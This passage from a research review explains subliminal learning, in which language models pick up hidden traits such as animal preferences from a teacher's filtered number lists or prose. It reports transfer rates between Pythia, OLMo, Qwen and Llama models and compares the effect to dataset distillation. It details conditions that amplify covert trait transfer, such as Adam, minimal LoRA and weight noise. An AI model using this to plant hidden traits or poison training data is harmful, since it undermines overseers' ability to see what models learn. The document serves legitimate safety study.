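The theorem does not cover the main owl experiment. The teacher in that experiment got the trait from an instruction, so its weights were identical to the student's and $\Delta$ was zero. Cloud and colleagues got the same effect with teachers fine-tuned to like an animal, which fits the theorem better. But their language-model students trained on sampled and filtered text, whereas the theorem assumes that the student trains on the teacher's exact, unfiltered outputs.

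The theorem concerns plain gradient descent, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer with it in three language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Transfer appeared reliably only with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, even though both methods fitted the numbers about equally well. Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent in Pythia-160M by using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs, so the earlier failures may have been due to the training settings.

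Finally, a lower trait loss need not visibly change what a model does. The probability of "owl" could double from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 without anyone noticing. A visible change may also not be quite the trait the researchers had in mind. A reader who repeated the owl experiment commented on Cloud and colleagues' post that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal about 1% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The student may have partly learned to produce the word more often in general. Tang and colleagues checked for this in Pythia-160M by measuring the probability of the animal's name in arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where it would make no sense. It rose much less there than in questions about preferences.

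## Hidden traits passed between different models, and the comparison with distilled images

Tang and colleagues looked for small effects between different models that Cloud and colleagues' tests could have missed. They trained tens of thousands of students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They found that transfer is much stronger when the two share a base model, but can happen even when they don't.

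### Changing one shared property at a time

Tang and colleagues used two families of small open models, Pythia (mostly with 160 million weights) and OLMo (with about a billion). Each family includes models that differ in only one respect, such as the random starting weights or the training text. (Some released Pythia models that should have had different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so Tang and colleagues trained replacements.)

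These models continue text and don't follow instructions, so each teacher learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, and then wrote lists of numbers. A student then trained on 10,000 of these lists. The student's preference is the average probability it gives to the animal's name as the next word in 50 similar sentences. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

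The table shows the share of students that ended with a higher probability than every control student, and those students' median gain in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
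| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance doesn't explain the results in the low rows. Among Pythia pairs with different weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, when chance would rarely have produced more than about 590. But the median gain of 0.8 points covers only the 19% of students that beat every control, so the typical student gained even less, though a few gained far more, up to 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general command of language. OLMo students had hardly any of this damage.

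The biggest drop in Pythia comes from changing only the data order, which cuts the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. The shared-base theorem doesn't apply here, because its "starting weights" are the weights at the beginning of fine-tuning, after pretraining. Two Pythias that began pretraining with the same random numbers but were trained on the text in a different order have different weights by then.

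In OLMo, the original random numbers seem to hardly matter. Pairs that shared them but were trained on different corpora did no better than pairs that shared neither. Sharing the corpus helped slightly more. Shared random numbers still helped in Pythia, perhaps because reordering a corpus is a smaller change than replacing it.

How well a trait transfers also depends on which model is the teacher. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from 13 stages of a model's pretraining and found that some stages, such as Pythia-160M after 85,000 steps, were good teachers but poor students. Multiplying a teacher score by a student score, with a correction for how close the two stages were, accounted for 95–98% of the variation in transfer. Transfer between two models may therefore be weak because the student responds weakly to numbers from any teacher, not because the two are badly matched.

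### Students that see the teacher's probabilities

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on soft labels. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and at each position the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on a stronger preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did.

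The preference is less well hidden here, because the soft labels include the teacher's probability for "bear". Tang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training only on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, with animal names removed. Transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but didn't vanish. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, so in that pair at least, the student had mostly learned the preference from the probabilities for animal names.

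Soft labels can pass on information even when the teacher and student share no weights. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher to memorise random points with random labels from three classes. They trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students that saw only the plain labels got about 30% right, which is no better than guessing. Students that saw the teacher's soft labels got about 50% right, although the held-out points had no pattern to discover.

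Behrens and Zdeborová explain that enough soft labels can determine the teacher's whole function, including its answers on points the student never sees. When the task was to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, some students recovered every held-out answer the teacher had memorised. This explanation doesn't require the teacher and student to share a base model. A list of numbers sampled from the teacher contains far less information about it than its full probabilities do, so a student is much less likely to reconstruct the teacher from the list.

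### Matching output layers

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) asked which of the shared weights matter. They returned to the MNIST experiment in which a student learns to classify digits by copying a teacher's extra outputs on images of noise. Each network's hidden layers turn an image into features $z$. One output layer, $\Omega_C$, turns the features into ten digit scores, and another, $\Omega_A$, turns them into the extra outputs.

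Brockers and colleagues replaced one part of the student's weights at a time with new random values, using 20 seeds for each test. With new weights in the hidden layers, students learned less but could still classify digits if they had enough extra outputs. A new $\Omega_A$ severely disrupted the transfer. With a new $\Omega_C$, accuracy stayed at chance however many extra outputs there were.

The student trains to make its extra outputs match the teacher's:

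$$\Omega_A z_S \approx \Omega_A z_T .$$

If both networks have the same $\Omega_A$ and it has enough outputs, the student can satisfy this by making its features $z_S$ equal to the teacher's features $z_T$. Its digit layer can then map those features to digits as the teacher's does. A student with a different digit layer would misclassify digits even with a perfect copy of the features, and training on noise never corrects that layer. Training does update the extra output layer, which can partly correct for a mismatch.

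The students' hidden layers didn't need to have the same architecture as the teacher's. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer also learned digits, and so did a convolutional network, as long as they shared both output layers with the teacher. The convolutional student needed smoothly varying noise, because independent random pixels didn't reliably activate its filters. Students much narrower or wider than the teacher mostly failed, the narrow ones because they couldn't copy the features and the wide ones because they overfitted the noise.

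Li and colleagues had found that a student with different starting weights stayed at 9.5% accuracy, which seems to conflict with this. The two results agree if that student had new output layers as well as new hidden layers. Li and colleagues' mathematics also suggests why the output layers matter so much. Training on the extra outputs for a noise image $u$ changes the digit scores for a real image $o$ through the kernel

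$$K(o,u) = \Omega_C\, K_z(o,u)\, \Omega_A^{\top},$$

where $K_z$ describes how training on $u$ changes the features of $o$. In a wide network, $K_z$ mostly links each feature to itself, and those links tend to be positive whatever the random hidden weights are. The output weights then largely decide whether a feature raises or lowers a digit's score. Two networks with the same output layers will therefore tend to agree on the sign, even if their hidden layers differ.

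Transfer can also fail between networks that start with identical weights. It collapsed when Brockers and colleagues gave two such networks a very large number of features, mainly because the student's extra output layer drifted during training.

A language model has a single output layer, with a row of weights for each token. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the rows for numbers act like the extra outputs, and the rows for animal names act like the digit layer. If so, models with compatible output layers could pass on traits even when their hidden layers differ. They haven't tested this in language models. Tang and colleagues' transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have similar tokens, is consistent with the idea, but they didn't measure how well the output layers matched.

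### Numbers from Qwen to Llama

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested larger models than the Pythia and OLMo models. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B students on them. The Qwen students named the cat as their favourite animal in 57–80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama students did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

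This suggests that a weak signal can pass between models that divide text into tokens differently, a case Brockers and colleagues had left open. But Feng and colleagues did only one run per setting, and they compared the Llama students with an untrained Llama rather than one trained on neutral numbers, so it's hard to tell how much of the small increase came from fine-tuning in general.

A failure to transfer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because transfer depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students on the same 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. A student trained by updating all its weights chose the cat 3% of the time. A student trained with the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the update to each weight matrix to very few directions, chose the cat 87% of the time. An experimenter who tried only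 the first method would have missed the effect, even though the teacher and student shared a base model.

The same caution applies to the failed transfer of letter counting to a different model. In *Beyond Owls*, the Nemotron student counted 9.5% of letters correctly, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the untrained model. The Qwen student, which learned from a comparable teacher built on the same base model, rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. Nemotron evidently gained nothing measurable from those 11,000 answers, but more data or other settings might have produced a small gain.

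### Steering vectors that work in one model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an explanation for why transfer between language models is weak. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's internal features to change its behaviour in a particular way. According to this account, an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. Removing the student's change along this vector eliminated more than half of its preference for cats.

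A vector that makes a model like cats has some effects that depend on meaning, such as more talk of cats, and others that are accidents of the particular model, such as a slight change in which numbers it chooses. A filter removes the effects that depend on meaning, but a student with the same base model can still learn the vector from the numbers and come to like cats. In a different base model, a liking for cats has different accidental effects, so training on the same numbers doesn't produce that liking.

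The paper tested this by extracting vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5-7B and from OLMo-3-7B. Adding a model's own vector reliably made it better at predicting text it had written with the trait. The vectors helped less reliably with text from the other model, and OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. When the two models were both versions of OLMo-3-7B, the vectors helped in every case.

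This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that attacks on internal features transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model but mostly fail between separately trained networks. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. The noise has no meaning, so the increase supports the paper's view that teacher and student share "the same meaningless connections".

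Steering vectors probably don't explain every hidden trait. *Beyond Owls* optimised a vector directly for letter counting and got 48.8% accuracy from Qwen, while the best student that learned from its teacher's unrelated answers reached 59.8%. That student also sometimes handled counts higher than any in the teacher's training, which the vector never did.

### Ordinary text passes between models more easily

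Ordinary writing can pass a preference between models more strongly than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an online post, describes student models from several families trained on a Gemma model's answers to everyday requests. The Gemma model favoured a particular place, person or religion, and filters had removed recognisable references to it from the answers. The students still came to favour it, and those from other families did so about as readily as the Gemma students.

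Readers of the post disputed whether this is the same phenomenon. One pointed out that some associations exist in the world, and so in every model that has learned about the world, while others exist only inside one model. Data that rely on the first kind should work in any model. Some students developed a preference for a closely related subject instead of the intended one, which supports this reading. Feng and colleagues found that a stricter filter roughly halved the effect in one comparison, suggesting that some meaningful references had survived the original filters.

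Ordinary text isn't always enough to pass a trait between different models, since the answers that failed to improve Nemotron's letter counting were also ordinary prose. A liking for a religion affects which words and images a writer chooses, and another model can recognise those. But it's hard to see how skill at counting letters would affect the meaning of a recipe or a summary.

Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes, describe a theory that allows for both outcomes. It approximates the log-probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, under a standing instruction $s$, as

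$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(p,r).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a vector representing the instruction $s$, and $\psi(p,r)$ is a vector representing the prompt $p$ and response $r$. Loving owls corresponds to the direction $\phi(\text{owls}) - \phi(\text{none})$. The vectors for answers written under the owl instruction tend to point slightly in this direction, and fine-tuning on thousands of these answers adds up the small effects.

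The theory assumes that $\psi$ is roughly the same in every model, so it predicts some transfer between models. Experiments described in the notes support this prediction, since examples selected using one model could influence another. But numbers worked less well in Llama than in Qwen. Together with the other results above, this suggests that $\psi$ is much more similar across models for sentences than for strings of numbers.

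### A common equation for images and traits

Distilled images and hidden traits can be described with the same equation. Suppose a network $B$ takes one small training step on inputs $b_1,\dots,b_n$ with targets $t_i$, using squared error. Its output on another input $a$ changes by about

$$\Delta f_B(a) \approx \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_B(a,b_i)\,\big(t_i - f_B(b_i)\big),$$

where $K_B$ is the neural tangent kernel of the receiving network.

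To make distilled images, the optimisation uses a network $A$ to choose $b_i$ and $t_i$ so that the sum, calculated with the kernel $K_A$, produces good answers on real photographs. Network $B$ has a different kernel, $K_B$, so the images work in $B$ only to the extent that $K_B$ matches $K_A$ on them.

With a hidden trait, $a$ is a question about the trait and the $b_i$ are the requests for numbers. The part of the student's change that comes from the trait is proportional to the product of the teacher's and student's kernels, as before, but now summed over all the requests:

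$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_B(a,b_i)\,K_A(b_i,a).$$

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and each kernel value has a typical size of 1. If teacher and student have the same kernel, every term is a square and the sum is about 10,000. If the kernels are unrelated, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is around 100, positive or negative. If the kernels have a correlation of 0.05, the sum is about 500, which is a twentieth of the same-model effect but clearly more than chance would produce. More examples make the effect easier to distinguish from chance, because the random part of the sum grows more slowly than the part due to the correlation. On this picture, the effect between different models should be weak and hard to find in a handful of runs.

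Like the shared-base theorem, this covers only one small training step, and it ignores differences between teacher and student that predate the trait. A long training run can align features that were quite different at the start, as it did in Brockers and colleagues' student models.

### Where the two cases agree

In both cases, data that depend on meaningless details work best in the network that made them, while more natural data transfer better to other networks. DIVER's redrawn cat images, for instance, worked less well in ConvNet but better in unseen networks. With language models, Li and colleagues had a Qwen teacher that favoured cats respond to three kinds of prompt. Students with the same base model chose the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on responses to random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions. Between different models, however, numbers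 pass on a preference less well than ordinary prose does.

How natural the data looks is only a rough guide to whether it will work across different networks, though. GLaD's untrained generator helped distilled images transfer without making them look like photographs, and Brockers and colleagues used images of noise to pass digit recognition between architectures. The equation requires both networks to respond to the data in similar ways. Photographs and sentences usually meet that requirement because both networks have learned from similar examples.

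Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other for both distilled images, as between DINO-v2 and EVA-02, and hidden traits. Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model with up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

### Where they differ

Distilled images are produced by optimisation, whereas a teacher's hidden signal is a by-product of ordinary writing. Brockers and colleagues make a similar distinction between subliminal learning and data-free distillation, which optimises synthetic inputs to resemble the teacher's training data. Optimisation allows 100 images to replace thousands, but it can also fit them to any peculiarity of the kernel $K_A$. An engineer can address this by adding more networks to the objective, as KIP did with several kernels. There is no such objective to change when a teacher writes numbers.

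The two cases also differ in how the networks start. Networks trained on distilled images usually begin from fresh random weights, and their architecture matters much more than the particular weights. Animal preferences show nearly the opposite pattern. Two Pythias with the same architecture but different weights and data order pass on very little. The closest parallels among distilled images are those Wang and colleagues made for a single known set of starting weights and those made for one pretrained encoder. CLP-DD's images, for instance, lost most of their value when they moved between vision transformers of the same size.

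The aims also differ. Distilled images are usually meant for a task such as recognising cats, where real photographs define the right answer for every network, although Wang and colleagues also distilled images meant to make a trained classifier fail. A preference for owls has no such outside standard, because it is only a fact about the teacher. Engineers want distilled images to work in any network, whereas people worried about hidden traits would prefer those traits to stay within one base model.

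Hidden traits weaken much more sharply than the effect of distilled images when the data is used to train a different model. Trained on the 100 CIFAR-10 images made by trajectory matching, ResNet-18 keeps about 73% of ConvNet's accuracy above guessing. Between Pythia models with different weights and data order, even the successful students gained only about 2% as much as students that shared their teacher's base model. Much of the difference is probably due to how much of the data other models can use. A distilled picture of a ship usually contains something ship-like that any network can use, along with patterns that only ConvNet can use. When a teacher's output has been filtered down to numbers, it contains very little that has the same effect on another model.

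The contrast is only partial. When trained on those 100 images, ResNet-50 keeps only about a third of ConvNet's accuracy above guessing, and successful OLMo students with different weights and a different corpus gained about a quarter as much as same-model students.

The comparison as a whole is an inference from the shared mathematics. Li and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' original paper, and Behrens and Zdeborová come closest to joining the two subjects by studying what a teacher's labels reveal beyond the examples they describe. But they did not optimise the inputs, and they studied memorised answers rather than preferences. A direct test would measure how closely the kernels agree within one set of networks, then pass both distilled images and a hidden trait between every pair. If the account is right, the same measurements should predict both kinds of transfer.
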